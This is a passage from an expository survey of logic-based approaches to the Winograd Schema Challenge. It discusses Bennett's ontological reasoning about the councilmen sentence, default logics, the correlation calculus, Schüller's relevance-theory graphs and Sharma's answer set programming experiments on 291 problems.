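To test the use of probabilities, Hofford added a rival rule, in which someone refuses a request because the person making it is afraid. Both rules match "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." According to the system's manual, *ROSS User's Guide and Reference Manual (Version 1.0)* (2014), Hofford gave the rival a probability of 2%, so the program chose the councilmen. That estimate is sensible for permits, but Hofford applied it to all refusals. If the program counted leaving the house as a harmful event, it would use the same 2% for the psychologists' sentence and choose the psychologists as the ones who are afraid. A better estimate would depend on what the person asked for and what he feared, and someone would have to supply one for each combination.

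### Facts about what enables what

Kehler's axiom does contain a condition that could help with the choice. A permit to demonstrate may enable people to cause violence, but a certificate of mental health does not enable anyone to leave the house. If the system had to prove this condition from its knowledge base before it used the axiom, it could reject the axiom for the psychologists and keep it for the councilmen. It would then need a stock of facts such as this one:

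```
Enable_to_cause(permit, demonstrators, violence)
```

Bennett thinks this idea is along the right lines but points out two difficulties. One is that the stock of facts would be too large for anyone to write down. It would include the fact that a knife enables an idiot to cause death, and similar facts for every object, kind of person and harm. An author could save effort with broader statements, such as that any tool enables any person to cause harm, but these would make the condition true almost everywhere and so useless for choosing a rule.

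The other difficulty is relevance, which would remain even if the stock were complete. Bennett imagines demonstrators who protest the council's approval of a permit for a knife-throwing festival because they fear violence. His sentence mentions a permit, demonstrators and violence, but the stored fact has no bearing on it, because the permit is for the festival and the feared violence would happen there. In Winograd's sentence the fact is relevant only because the reader takes the permit to be for the demonstrators' own event and the violence to be something that might happen at it. Neither connection is stated in the sentence, and neither is in the knowledge base, since both concern this particular permit and event.

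### Identities that readers assume

To show how much readers assume, Bennett wrote a story in which the sentence "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" is true and "they" refers to the demonstrators. Some Dutch clog makers are traveling to Lagos to demonstrate against import tariffs. They stop in Bolzano, Italy, and ask the council for a permit for some farmers they know who want to grow tulips in Colombia. Under the rules of the scheme, the farmers must be able to defend their land against drug cartels. One of the clog makers lets slip that the group fears violence from the Nigerian authorities at its demonstration. The councillors conclude that the farmers are probably just as timid and refuse the permit.

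Bennett does not think that the original sentence is really ambiguous, and calls his own interpretation complex and artificial. He wrote the story to bring out the identities that a reader normally takes for granted:

- The city that the councillors govern is the city where the demonstration will take place.
- The people who asked for the permit are the people who would use it.
- The event that the permit allows is the demonstration.
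- The violence that someone fears would happen at that event.

All four are false in the story. A reader who sees only the sentence assumes them without noticing, and the usual answer depends on them.

Such assumptions are usually safe, on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, because speakers cooperate with their listeners and give as much information as they need and no more. Someone who knew that the permit was for a tulip farm in Colombia, and wanted to be understood, would have mentioned it. Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and Cohn (2018), in *The Role of Pragmatics in Solving the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that a wrong reading of a schema is often consistent with the facts about the world, and that the speaker's likely intention rules it out. Their example is the trophy that is "too large" for the suitcase. If both are shaped like vases, with a wide base, a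 narrow stem and a wide top, the trophy may fit exactly, and enlarging the suitcase could stop it from fitting. The suitcase would then be too large. Even a system with perfect knowledge of geometry could reject this reading only on the ground that an ordinary speaker would have mentioned something so unusual.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

These objections are instances of what McCarthy, in the late 1970s, named the qualification problem. Commonsense rules hold in normal circumstances, and nobody can list in advance everything that would make the circumstances abnormal. One of his examples was a rowing boat, which will carry people across a river provided that it has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on.

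Kehler's axiom has exceptions of the same kind. A council may fear violence from a group that advocates it, know that a permit would help the group, and still grant the permit because a court has ordered it to or because the group is blackmailing its members. If the axiom were written in ordinary logic without exceptions, a single blackmailed council that granted the permit would contradict it. Writing in every exception as a condition would prevent a system from applying the axiom until it had proved that there was no court order, no blackmail and nothing else of the kind, and a sentence of a dozen words never gives it enough information to do that.

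Researchers designed default logics to escape this choice. In the version that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, a rule has the form "if A is true, and nothing known rules out B, conclude C". McCarthy's own proposal from the same year, called circumscription, has the system assume that as few things as possible are abnormal. Answer set programming obtains a similar effect with `not`, which the program for the bank sentence used for the protective vest. A default version of the councilmen axiom could look like this:

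```
refuse(X,Y,Z) :- fear(X,V), advocate(Y,V), enables(Z,Y,V), not exception(X,Y,Z).
exception(X,Y,Z) :- blackmails(Y,X), wants(Y,Z).
```

Given a council that fears violence, a group that advocates it and a permit that would enable it, the solver concludes that the council refuses. If someone adds the facts that the group wants the permit and is blackmailing the council, the solver withdraws this conclusion. The author can add the court order later as one more line without changing the first rule. Default logics thus let a system act on a rule without proving that nothing is abnormal, and withdraw a conclusion without contradiction.

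The author of the rules must still supply the exceptions. The solver treats an unwritten exception as one that does not exist, so it concludes just as firmly that the council refuses when the author has merely forgotten about blackmail. Richard-Bollans and colleagues discuss a case in which the exceptions multiply. If Sam chopped down a tree, one assumes that he used an axe, unless one knows that he was holding a sword. An author could add a separate default for the sword, but would then need one for a saw, and the process "would continue ad infinitum". They would prefer a more general rule that if someone performs an action while holding a tool suitable for it, one assumes that they used that tool. This replaces a long list with one line, but the knowledge base must then specify which tools are suitable for which actions.

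Defaults can also conflict. In a 1986 example, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a person who loads a gun, waits, and fires at a man. By default, things stay as they are, so the gun stays loaded and the man dies. But by default the man also stays alive, which can happen if the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait. The default logics of the time treated both outcomes as equally valid. Other researchers then devised logics that give only the expected outcome, by treating time and causation in special ways. When rules about fear, permits and certificates conflict, however, someone still has to decide which rule takes priority, as Hofford did with the 2%.

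Default rules also fit schemas poorly because they predict whether to expect a refusal, whereas a schema already states the refusal and the system must find the reason for it. To do that, the system must run its rules backwards, from the conclusion to the conditions. The psychologists' sentence contains no exception to Kehler's axiom that a `not` could detect. The psychologists refused for a different reason, and a system won't find that reason by handling the exceptions to one rule more carefully. Choosing between explanations requires abduction, which needs weights or probabilities that fit the case.

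### Bennett's case for logic

Bennett's response to these difficulties is to ask for more knowledge, of a more general kind. He replaces the single axiom with a chain of smaller principles, most of which do not mention demonstrators. For the "feared" sentence the chain runs roughly as follows, where "can explain" is a relation that Bennett defines so that two links can join into one:

1. To fear violence is to believe that some possible violent event would be bad for oneself. This is part of the meaning of "fear".
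2. Believing that an event would be bad for oneself can explain trying to prevent it.
3. Trying to prevent an event can explain refusing to authorize a permit for it.

The last principle requires a description of what a permit is. Bennett's description has six parts: an authority that issues the permit, a person or group that receives it, an activity it allows, a place, a period of time, and rules about who is eligible. A sentence may mention only one or two of these, but the system can infer that the others exist and reason about them as unnamed things. Such a description is part of an ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things there are and how they relate.

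The richer description helps determine which rule applies. A certificate of mental health does not allow an event, so principle 3 does not apply to the psychologists, and the wrong answer no longer follows. The chain also does not require the demonstrators to advocate violence. Bennett notes that if the council refuses the organizers of a funfair a permit "because they feared violence", readers still take "they" to be the council, and the same chain covers that case. It also covers a council that fears one particular troublemaker will turn up.

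The chain has a gap between its second and third links. Principles 1 and 2 yield an event that the councilmen fear and try to prevent, while Principle 3 concerns the event that the permit would allow. Nothing so far establishes that these are the same event, and if they are different, the fear does not explain the refusal. The same gap appears if the system must also derive why violence would be bad for the councilmen. Bennett's explanation is that a council is responsible for its city and a violent event is bad for the place where it happens, but this helps only if the demonstration takes place in that city.

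To close such gaps, he proposes a default rule for identities. If a system can infer that two things exist and stand in some relation, and nothing it knows rules out their being the same thing, it may assume that they are. The rule makes the unconscious habit that misleads readers of the clog makers' story a step of inference. Once the system learned the full story, it would give up the identity, because growing tulips in Colombia cannot be the same event as demonstrating in Lagos.

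Bennett warns that the rule may be too strong. Applied without restraint, it would treat the councilmen and the demonstrators as the same people unless the knowledge base ruled this out, for example by stating that nobody refuses himself a permit. Whoever writes the knowledge base must therefore still list exceptions, now by foreseeing which things a system might wrongly treat as one. This may still be an improvement, because facts about which kinds of things can't be identical are useful for many sentences, and an ontology that separates people, places, documents and events already contains many of them.

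Bennett describes his investigation as only partially successful. He gives formulas but no proof system or semantics to determine exactly what follows from them. He aimed to derive the correct reading and to show that the incorrect one does not follow, but he only sketches the derivation and does not show the second part. He works through only the sentence with "feared".

Even so, Bennett concludes that logic with ontologies is "still a good approach", and gives two reasons to think that some of the work can be reused across schemas. First, the principles about motives are general, since people in many schemas act to bring about what is good for them or avoid what is bad. Second, identities between unmentioned things are common. From an informal look at other schemas, he estimates that about 75% require the reader to recognise such identities as well as resolve the pronoun, though often less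 conspicuously than in the councilmen sentence.

Bennett's evidence that an author could build up coverage piece by piece is a set of rules about thanking. Hong and Bennett (2020), in *Tackling Domain-Specific Winograd Schemas with Knowledge-Based Reasoning and Machine Learning*, used keywords to pick out the problems on this subject, so that they could write rules for a restricted domain. Bennett reports that the rules cover about 0.4% of WinoGrande, a later collection of tens of thousands of schema-like problems, and he thinks this small fraction lends credibility to the plan of adding one domain after another. At that rate, covering the whole collection would take 250 domains, provided that no two overlapped and every new subject was as common as thanking. The second condition is unlikely to hold, because authors would naturally begin with the common subjects, so each later set of rules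 would cover less.

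## Correlation and relevance in place of proof

Bennett hoped to show that the incorrect reading of the councilmen sentence does not follow. Proving that reading false would be a stronger result, and for many schemas no set of true axioms can do so. Richard-Bollans and colleagues discuss one in which Tom throws his school bag down to Ray after "he" has reached the top of the stairs. Readers take "he" to be Tom, or Ray if "bottom" replaces "top". People can only throw things down to someone lower than themselves, but this does not prove that "he" is Tom, because Tom could be standing on a balcony above the stairs, waiting for Ray to reach the top. Neither the sentence nor anything people know about bags and stairs rules this out. Axioms that proved the answer "Tom" would therefore have to include at least one that is false in a house with such a balcony.

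Readers can resolve a Winograd sentence without a proof, by judging one reading more plausible than the other. In 2014 and 2015 researchers proposed two formal substitutes for proof. Peter Schüller looked for the reading that ties the sentence most closely to background knowledge. A group in Texas and Nebraska asked whether each clause of the sentence makes the other more believable.

### Clauses that make each other plausible

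In *The Winograd Schema Challenge and Reasoning about Correlation* (2015), Bailey, Harrison and colleagues start from Hobbs's idea that finding a coherent reading of a text also settles what its pronouns refer to. They replace the pronoun with a candidate referent. The two resulting clauses are positively correlated if hearing either one would make the other more plausible to a listener. "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit" is correlated in this way with "the city councilmen feared violence", and also with "the demonstrators advocated violence".

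The opposite test applies to "although". In one schema, whose special word is the conjunction, Pete envies Martin "because" or "although" he is very successful. "He" is Martin with "because" but Pete with "although", since a successful man has less reason for envy. In the "although" version, the two clauses are negatively correlated, meaning that each makes the other less plausible.

Linguists usually distinguish more than two ways for clauses to fit together. Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides, who developed one of the best-known theories, have about 14, including explanation, elaboration and contrast. Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2015 paper, counts the reduction to two as an advantage in his undergraduate thesis because it simplifies both the reasoning and the knowledge that someone has to write down (*The Theory of Correlation Formulas and Their Application to Discourse Coherence*).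 However, correlation has no direction. "The trophy doesn't fit because the suitcase is too small" and "The suitcase is too small because the trophy doesn't fit" would get the same formula, although only the first makes sense. This probably matters little for choosing between two candidates, since the order of cause and effect is the same whichever one replaces the pronoun.

### Five rules and a suitcase

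Bailey and colleagues write F ⊕ G for "F and G are correlated". Their correlation calculus extends ordinary logic with five rules for deriving such formulas. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Rule | Given | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | F implies G | F ⊕ G |
| Replacement | F and G are equivalent, and F ⊕ H | G ⊕ H |
| Symmetry | F ⊕ G | G ⊕ F |
| Negation | F ⊕ G | ¬F ⊕ ¬G |
| Substitution | F ⊕ G, containing variables | the same formula with particular things in place of the variables |

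Replacement works on either side of ⊕. "F is negatively correlated with G" is shorthand for F ⊕ ¬G, so negative correlation requires no separate rules.

Their main example is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." To justify the answer "the suitcase", they derive a correlation between the trophy's not fitting and the suitcase's being small. T stands for the trophy and S for the suitcase:

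```
 1.  trophy(T)
 2.  suitcase(S)
 3.  brown(S)
 4.  for every x:  suitcase(x) → physical_object(x)
 5.  for every z:  physical_object(z) → (small(z) ↔ ¬large(z))
 6.  fit_into(x, y) ⊕ large(y)

 7.  ¬large(S) ↔ small(S)            from 2, 4 and 5, by ordinary logic
 8.  fit_into(T, S) ⊕ large(S)       from 6, by substitution
 9.  ¬fit_into(T, S) ⊕ ¬large(S)     from 8, by negation
10.  ¬fit_into(T, S) ⊕ small(S)      from 7 and 9, by replacement
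```

Lines 1 to 3 come from the sentence and lines 4 to 6 are background knowledge. The derivation depends mainly on line 6, the axiom that something fitting into y is correlated with y being large. For the twin sentence, with "big" in place of "small", Bailey and colleagues replace line 6 with `fit_into(x, y) ⊕ small(x)`, and a similar derivation gives the trophy as the answer.

They derive only the correct answer for each sentence. A system with both axioms could also reject the incorrect answer. Substituting T and S in the second axiom gives `fit_into(T, S) ⊕ small(T)`, and the negation rule turns this into `¬fit_into(T, S) ⊕ ¬small(T)`. If the trophy does not fit, a small trophy is therefore less plausible, while line 10 makes a small suitcase more plausible. With line 6 alone, the system would have no derivation for the trophy. Michael points out that the rules by themselves cannot show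 that a formula has no derivation, which is one reason the calculus needed a precise account of what ⊕ means.

### What the formula means in probabilities

That account uses probabilities. Imagine a listener who assigns a probability to every complete description of the situation. F ⊕ G holds for this listener if

P(F and G) > P(F) × P(G)

which means that F and G occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If G has a probability above zero, this is the same as P(F | G) > P(F), so that learning G raises the probability of F.

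Suppose the listener thinks there is a 40% chance that the trophy doesn't fit, a 50% chance that the suitcase is small, and a 30% chance of both. If the two statements were independent, the chance of both would be 20%, so they are correlated. Learning that the suitcase is small raises the chance that the trophy doesn't fit from 40% to 60%, and learning that the trophy doesn't fit raises the chance that the suitcase is small from 50% to 75%. The negation rule holds here too, since the chance that the trophy fits and the suitcase is large is 40%, compared with 30% under independence.

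Bailey and colleagues proved that all five rules are sound, meaning that if a rule's premises hold for a listener, so does its conclusion, whatever the listener's exact probabilities. An author therefore does not have to supply numbers, whereas Hobbs's group did for abduction and Hofford did for the rule with 2%. But without numbers the calculus cannot compare the strengths of correlations. In Bennett's example, psychologists refuse their patients a certificate of mental health "because they feared leaving their own house". If one axiom connected refusing with the refuser's fear, and another connected being refused a certificate with the applicant's fears, both readings would come out as positively correlated and a system could not rank them.

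The rules correlate any statement the listener already knows to be true with every other statement. If F is known to be true, then every statement G implies F, and the implication and symmetry rules yield F ⊕ G. Yet F should not be correlated with anything, because no message can make it more plausible. Bailey and colleagues accept the rules' result and count F ⊕ G as holding whenever the listener knows for certain that F or G is true or false.

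This means line 6 does not need to specify that y is a container, because if y is a brick, nothing fits into it and the formula holds trivially. It also means the program has to treat the first clause, that the trophy does not fit, as something the listener has not yet heard. If the program stored that clause as a known fact before testing the candidates, every possible second clause would be correlated with it and both candidates would pass.

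### Why correlations do not chain

F can be correlated with G, and G with H, without F being correlated with H. Transitivity therefore fails as a sixth rule, though it looks natural. Bailey and colleagues show this with two independent statements, p and q, each with a probability of one half. With two fair coins, for example, p could be "the first coin landed heads" and q "the second coin landed heads".

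1. The statement p is correlated with "at least one coin landed heads". Learning p raises the probability of at least one head from 3/4 to 1.
2. "At least one coin landed heads" is correlated with q. Learning it raises the probability of q from 1/2 to 2/3.
3. But p is not correlated with q. Both coins land heads with probability 1/4, which is exactly 1/2 × 1/2.

An ordinary implication does not extend a correlation either. The statement p is correlated with "both coins landed heads", which implies q, yet p gives no information about q.

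None of the five rules combines two correlations, which limits what the calculus can do with a store of general knowledge. Every correlation a system derives therefore comes from a single correlation axiom or a single implication, and an axiom can connect two clauses only if it already mentions what they describe, or something equivalent. Bennett's account of the councilmen goes from fearing violence to trying to prevent it, and then to refusing the permit. If those steps were only correlations, a system could not join them, and someone would have to write an axiom linking fearing directly to refusing.

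Implications do chain in ordinary logic, so an author could do the multi-step reasoning there and use the implication rule once at the end. Bailey and colleagues do this for "The sculpture rolled off the shelf because it wasn't anchored." Their axiom is that an anchored physical object does not roll off a surface. The sculpture is a physical object and the shelf is a surface, so if the sculpture rolled off, it wasn't anchored. The implication rule turns this into a correlation. For the twin sentence, which has "level" in place of "anchored", their axiom is that nothing rolls off a level surface. They admit that this would be better as a default, because an earthquake can roll a sculpture off a level shelf. A system that gets its correlations from implications therefore has the old difficulty with exceptions, and the calculus cannot withdraw a conclusion.

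### Seventy-two sentences and six answers

To find out how widely the idea applies, Bailey and colleagues annotated the first 100 sentences in Davis's collection. They found a positive correlation in 64 and a negative one in 8, so their analysis may apply to 72. These counts describe sentences with the correct answer already filled in. They do not show whether the wrong candidate would also produce a correlation, or how hard the axioms would be to write.

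They justified answers only for sentences from three schemas: the trophy, the sculpture, and a man who couldn't lift his son because "he" was so weak or so heavy. For each schema they wrote out the derivation for one sentence and gave the axiom needed for its twin, covering six sentences in all. They worked by hand, with axioms written to fit these examples. Golovin, Claßen and Schwering (2017), in *Reasoning about Conditional Beliefs for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, note that there was no program that could automate the reasoning or allow a comparison with other systems.

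Some later papers mistakenly give 72 as a score, when it is the number of sentences that fit Bailey and colleagues' pattern. Sharma (2019), in *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge*, writes that Schüller, and Bailey and colleagues, "solve 8 and 72 WSC problems respectively" using knowledge that people provided.

In his thesis, Michael divides the challenge into three problems: working out what kind of knowledge it takes, building a store of that knowledge, and applying it to pronouns. The calculus addresses the third. He considers tailored axioms unavoidable in a demonstration because no database of correlation formulas exists. He hopes that a real system could manage with axioms that are few or general enough to write by hand or extract from data, though its proofs would be longer. The calculus has no rule for joining two correlations, so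 most of the extra steps would have to be ordinary logic.

Existing databases could supply the easier lines of a derivation. Bailey and colleagues point out that WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, supports line 4 of the trophy derivation (that suitcases are physical objects). But the answer depends on line 6, and they leave generating such axioms automatically to future work.

Michael also criticizes the step from English to logic. A person chose `¬fit_into(T, S)` as the translation of the first clause without following fixed principles, so the translator may have done some of the reasoning that was supposed to happen in the calculus. He therefore connects the calculus to Discourse Representation Theory, a formal account of how the meaning of a text builds up from sentence to sentence.

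### What "too large" means

The trophy derivation leaves out a good deal of the English. "Too small" becomes "small", and by line 5 every object is either small or large, with nothing in between. Ernest Davis had looked at the meaning of such words more closely in a 2013 paper, *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning in Interpreting Text and Narrative*. Richard-Bollans and colleagues quote four definitions of "a is smaller than b" from it:

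1. The volume of a is less than the volume of b.
2. The diameter of a, the greatest distance between any two of its points, is less than the diameter of b.
3. The region that a occupies is part of the region that b occupies.
4. Some enlargement of a, with its shape unchanged, is identical to b.

The choice of definition matters for explaining the sentence. Calling the trophy too large for the suitcase suggests that a smaller trophy would fit, so we can ask of each definition whether anything smaller than an object that fits must also fit. Under the third definition it must, because it can take up part of the same space. Under the first it need not, because a fishing rod can have less volume than a trophy and still be too long for the suitcase. Under the second it need not either, because a football has a smaller diameter than a large laptop but won't fit in a slim briefcase that holds the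 laptop. Under the fourth, a scaled-down copy always fits if the space inside the suitcase is a plain box, but it might not fit if the trophy and suitcase are shaped like vases.

A full logical treatment would need a definition of fitting, a choice among the senses of "smaller", and some facts about the shapes of suitcases. It could then explain why size matters, and a system could use it to work out when an oddly shaped suitcase is an exception. Line 6 requires none of this and gives the answer that readers give, because large containers tend to hold more things. But a system that has only this line cannot work out whether the axiom still applies to a vase-shaped suitcase.

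Richard-Bollans and colleagues think such correlations are too crude. They borrow a comparison from work on how people interpret remarks in conversation. One could store a convention that "There is a howling gale in here!" is a request to close the window, but this would leave out how a listener gets from the remark to the request, which depends on the context. They apply a similar criticism to a schema in which a large ball crashes right through a table because "it" is made of steel or styrofoam. Saying that steel things are more likely to crash through other things than the reverse does little to explain the answer for "steel", and even "steel is hard" would explain more.

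Levesque illustrated the limits of stored correlations with an invented material, XYZZY. If the ball crashed through the table because "it" was made of XYZZY, nobody can tell what "it" is. Once people learn that XYZZY is 98% air, they choose the table. A stored correlation between styrofoam and getting crashed through doesn't help here, but a general fact about light materials would. This criticism applies mainly to systems that collect correlations about particular words, since someone could add an axiom about light materials to the calculus.

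Their own suggestion for vague words is to assume a clear case unless there is reason not to. A sphere of radius 1 is smaller than a sphere of radius 2 by all four of Davis's definitions, so this pair is a prototype of "smaller". Given a sentence saying that a trophy is too large, a system would first assume that the objects differ in size in every sense, so it would not have to decide which sense the speaker meant. If the definitions conflict, it would look for cases that satisfy most of them.

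Richard-Bollans and colleagues want a system to store several definitions of a phrase, not just the typical one, and use the context to choose between them. For example, a system might take x to be "at the top of" y if x is on y and no part of y is higher than x. By that definition, Tom is not at the top of the stairs when he stands one step below the last, although most people would say he is. A man on the top floor of a building is not on its highest part either, but people may say he is at the top.

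### Schüller's graphs and the theory of relevance

In *Tackling Winograd Schemas by Formalizing Relevance Theory in Knowledge Graphs*, Schüller (2014) dealt more directly with the choice between readings. He considered sentences for which both readings describe a possible world, so world knowledge alone cannot exclude either. People still strongly prefer one reading, which he attributed to how they interpret what others say.

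He started from relevance theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson set out in *Relevance* (1986; second edition, Sperber and Wilson 1995). They proposed replacing all of Grice's maxims, including the one about giving as much information as needed, with a single principle of relevance. Information is relevant to someone who can draw a worthwhile conclusion from it, and it is more relevant the more such conclusions it yields and the less effort they take. One important kind of conclusion, the contextual implication, follows from the new information combined with what the listener already believes, but from neither alone.

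To turn this into something a program could compute, Schüller used a simplified version of the graphs with which Roger Schank, known for his work on scripts, had represented the meaning of sentences. The points of a graph, called nodes, stand for such things as objects, and the lines between them for relations. He represented both the sentence and the background knowledge in this form. Spooner, who reviews logical approaches to the challenge, describes the method in two steps. A program finds the places where a background graph has the same structure as part of the sentence's graph, and then merges the matching nodes. Different ways of merging correspond to different readings, and Schüller preferred those that do well on two criteria:

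- Most nodes of the background knowledge merge with nodes from the sentence, so that little of it is left hanging.
- The background knowledge connects parts of the sentence that had no connection before. This is his version of a contextual implication.

He encoded the task in answer set programming and applied the criteria as scores, which the solvers can use to rank the combinations they find.

In one of his examples, Sam's drawing hangs just above Tina's, and "it" looks much better with another one below it. The graph has nodes for Sam's drawing, Tina's drawing, "it" and "another one". Schüller's constraints are that Sam's drawing and Tina's are different, that "it" is one of the two, and that "it" and "another one" are different. The background knowledge includes a small graph for the fact that if one thing is above a second, then the second is below the first. The readings compare roughly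 as follows:

| | "It" is Sam's drawing | "It" is Tina's drawing |
|---|---|---|
| The other drawing, below "it" | Tina's | a third one |
| What matches "is above" in the background fact | Sam's is above Tina's | Sam's is above Tina's |
| What matches "is below" in the background fact | Tina's is below Sam's | nothing |
| Does the fact connect the two clauses? | yes | no |

If "it" is Tina's drawing, the one below it cannot be Sam's, which hangs above, so there must be a third drawing not mentioned earlier in the sentence. This is possible, but then the background fact about above and below has nothing to connect. If "it" is Sam's drawing, "another one" can be Tina's, and the background fact connects the end of the sentence to its beginning. Both criteria favor Sam's drawing, which is the correct answer. When "above" replaces "below" at the end, the same reasoning leads to Tina's.

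Spooner reports that the criteria gave the right answer for every schema Schüller evaluated, and Sharma credits him with 8 problems. Schüller had selected schemas with ambiguities of this kind. He also built the graphs for both the sentences and the background knowledge by hand, so only the matching and ranking were automatic. Spooner thinks existing parsers could probably produce the sentence graphs, but that supplying accurate and sufficiently specific background knowledge would be much harder.

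Schüller also reported how sensitive the results were to changes in the parameters. One worry is that, when a criterion depends on the number of matching nodes, splitting a fact into more nodes may change its score without changing what it states. Probabilities could offer a firmer basis for the ranking. Researchers have recently used them to model accounts of conversation in Grice's tradition, and Unger and Buschmeier (2025) do the same for relevance theory in *Conversational Implicatures*.

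### Which assumption to give up

Richard-Bollans and colleagues found Schüller's results reasonable for preliminary research and thought the approach worth developing. They liked that one can inspect the merged graph to see how the program arrived at its answer. They also agreed with him that researchers should keep detailed definitions of words and simplify by using rough rules of thumb to choose which definitions and assumptions apply to a given sentence.

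Their analysis of the school bag shows how many assumptions a short sentence can involve. To conclude that Tom is at the top of the stairs, a reader assumes that Tom and Ray started in the same place, that whoever reached the top had gone up, and that the other had not moved. Grice's principle that speakers should give enough information supports the first assumption, because if Tom had been on a balcony and this mattered, the writer should have mentioned it.

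The assumption fails when the stairs become a swimming pool, so that Tom throws the bag down to Ray after "he" has reached the top of the pool. It is hard to throw a bag down through water, so "he" must be Ray, who has come up to the surface while Tom stands somewhere above the pool. The writer has not said that the two are no longer in the same place.

One can keep the assumption by giving up the usual senses of "top" and "down". Perhaps Tom and Ray are both standing in the pool, the "top" is one end of it, and Tom throws the bag "down" toward the other end. Then "he" is Tom. Richard-Bollans and colleagues do not call this reading wrong, but they prefer Ray. If the words have their usual senses, a reader can infer that Tom and Ray are not both in the water, so the writer had no need to mention it. On the other reading, the writer used "top" and "down" in unusual senses for no apparent reason.

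This account of one sentence is convincing, but to automate it, a program would have to recognize that throwing a bag through water is harder to believe than two people being in different places, and that using "top" for the end of a pool is less likely than either. Richard-Bollans and colleagues suggest using heuristics for such comparisons but do not specify or test any. Anyone building the system would have to decide how much each departure from the normal case should count, as Hobbs's group did with the weights in TACITUS.

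## Matching a sentence to a rule: three experiments that separate the difficulties

Schüller's graphs and the correlation calculus both require a person to translate the English and supply the background knowledge first. A program that answers schemas on its own has to do both jobs, and a demonstration that skips them can't show which would cause more failures. In 2019 Arpit Sharma, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, measured this with a system in which either a person or software could do each job. Sharma ran it three times on 291 problems. It answered 240 when a person did both jobs, 200 when software did the translation, and 120 when software also extracted the knowledge.

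### Finding a rule inside a sentence

Sharma's main example is "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak." Its twin has "heavy" in place of "weak". Besides the sentence, the pronoun and the two candidates, the system needs one piece of knowledge. This always has the same form: an English sentence, then a statement that two of its nouns stand for the same thing. For the lifting problem it is:

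```
IF    person1 cannot lift someone because person2 is weak
THEN  person1 is the same as person2
```

Like Schüller's method, the system works on graphs. Every noun, pronoun, verb, adjective and adverb in the sentence becomes a node, and labeled lines between the nodes show how the words relate. One line marks the man as the agent of "lift" (the one lifting), and another marks the son as its recipient. Each noun or pronoun node is assigned one of 20 broad classes, such as person, object or event. The class of any other word is its dictionary form, so the class of "could" is "can". The IF part of the rule becomes a graph in the same way, and the THEN part adds a line labeled "is same as" between person1 and person2.

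The program then goes through four steps:

1. It sets aside the class labels in the sentence's graph, which leaves ten words and the relations between them.
2. It does the same with the rule's graph and also sets aside the "is same as" line, which leaves eight words.
3. It looks for a copy of the rule's graph inside the sentence's graph. Every word in the rule must have a partner of the same class in the sentence, and every relation between two words in the rule must also hold between their partners.
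4. It finds the pronoun's partner in the rule. If the "is same as" line joins this to a candidate's partner, that candidate is the answer.

For the lifting sentence, exactly one copy exists:

| Part of the graph | In the rule | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of "lift" | person1 | the man |
| Recipient of "lift" | someone | the son |
| The one who is weak | person2 | "he" |
| Cause | "weak" causes "lift" | "weak" causes "lift" |
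| Words attached to "lift" | "can", "not" | "could", "not" |
| Verb attached to "weak" | "is" | "was" |

"He" matches person2 and "the man" matches person1. The rule equates person1 with person2, so "he" refers to the man. The words "his" and "so" match nothing in the rule, but this does not matter, because the sentence may contain extra words as long as every part of the rule has a match.

An answer set solver does the searching. Sharma gives it every line of both graphs as a fact and lets it propose any pairing of words. Further rules then remove the proposals that do not amount to a copy. With the names simplified, two of them are:

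```
:- matches(X,Y), class(X,C), not class(Y,C).
:- rule_edge(Y1,R,Y2), matches(X1,Y1), matches(X2,Y2), not sentence_edge(X1,R,X2).
```

The first line removes any proposal that pairs a word X in the sentence with a word Y in the rule that has a different class. The sentence has four words for people ("man", "his", "son" and "he") and the rule has three, so this check alone allows 24 pairings. The second line removes any proposal in which a relation R joins two words in the rule but not their partners in the sentence. Person1 is the agent of "lift" in the rule, and only the man is its agent in the sentence, so person1 must be the man. The same check identifies the other two people, which leaves one pairing.

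Sharma chose answer set programming because it makes the matching easy to change. Suppose the rule has "frail" where the sentence has "weak". The classes differ, so the program finds no copy and gives no answer. To fix this, Sharma replaces the first line above with three others. The first accepts a pair of words with the same class, the second accepts a pair of synonyms, and the third removes any proposal containing a pair that neither accepts. Once someone adds the fact that "weak" and "frail" are synonyms, the program answers "the man" again.

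Sharma also suggests a line that would accept any two words whose similarity exceeds some threshold. This would be riskier because many schemas have opposites as their special words, and similarity measures computed from text often rate opposites as close, since people use them in the same contexts. If "large" counted as similar to "small", a rule written for one version of the trophy sentence would match the other version and give the wrong answer.

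### What 240 correct answers mean

In all three experiments the program either gave the correct answer or gave none, so the results differ only in how many problems it could handle:

| Who made the graphs | Who supplied the rules | Problems answered | Further problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | 240 of 291 (82%) | 51 |
| Software | A person | 200 (69%) | 40 |
| Software | Software, from sentences a person had searched for | 120 (41%) | 80 |

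The 240 in the top row is the number of problems in the collection that Sharma judged a rule of the IF–THEN form could settle, so it is not an ordinary score. Sharma then wrote the graphs for those 240, and the program answered every one. Sharma also proved that the program gives exactly the answers that follow from a formal definition of the "most natural resolution" of a pronoun. That definition refers to the rule someone has supplied, not to what readers think, so the proof guarantees that the matching is correct but not that the rule is.

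The rule for the lifting problem is nearly a copy of the sentence, with "person1" for "the man" and "person2" for "he". It adds the statement that person1 and person2 are the same, which is the answer to the question, so whoever wrote the rule had already resolved the pronoun. The experiment shows that if a person supplies the right rule and an accurate graph, the program can carry the answer from the rule to the graph. It does not show how many new sentences the rules would cover.

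The rule would also answer "The nurse could not lift the patient because she was weak." But it needs a synonym fact to cover "carry", and it cannot handle the twin sentence, which has "heavy" and no word of the class "weak". For that sentence, an author has to write another rule, which equates the heavy person with the one who could not be lifted. By contrast, Kehler's axiom about refusing, fearing and advocating covered both versions of the councilmen sentence.

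Sharma argues for explicit rules because they attach a property to a role, whereas word statistics attach it to a word. In "The fish ate the worm. It was tasty," the knowledge needed is that something eaten may be tasty, so "it" is the worm. A method based on how often words occur together may choose the fish, because people write about tasty fish more often than tasty worms.

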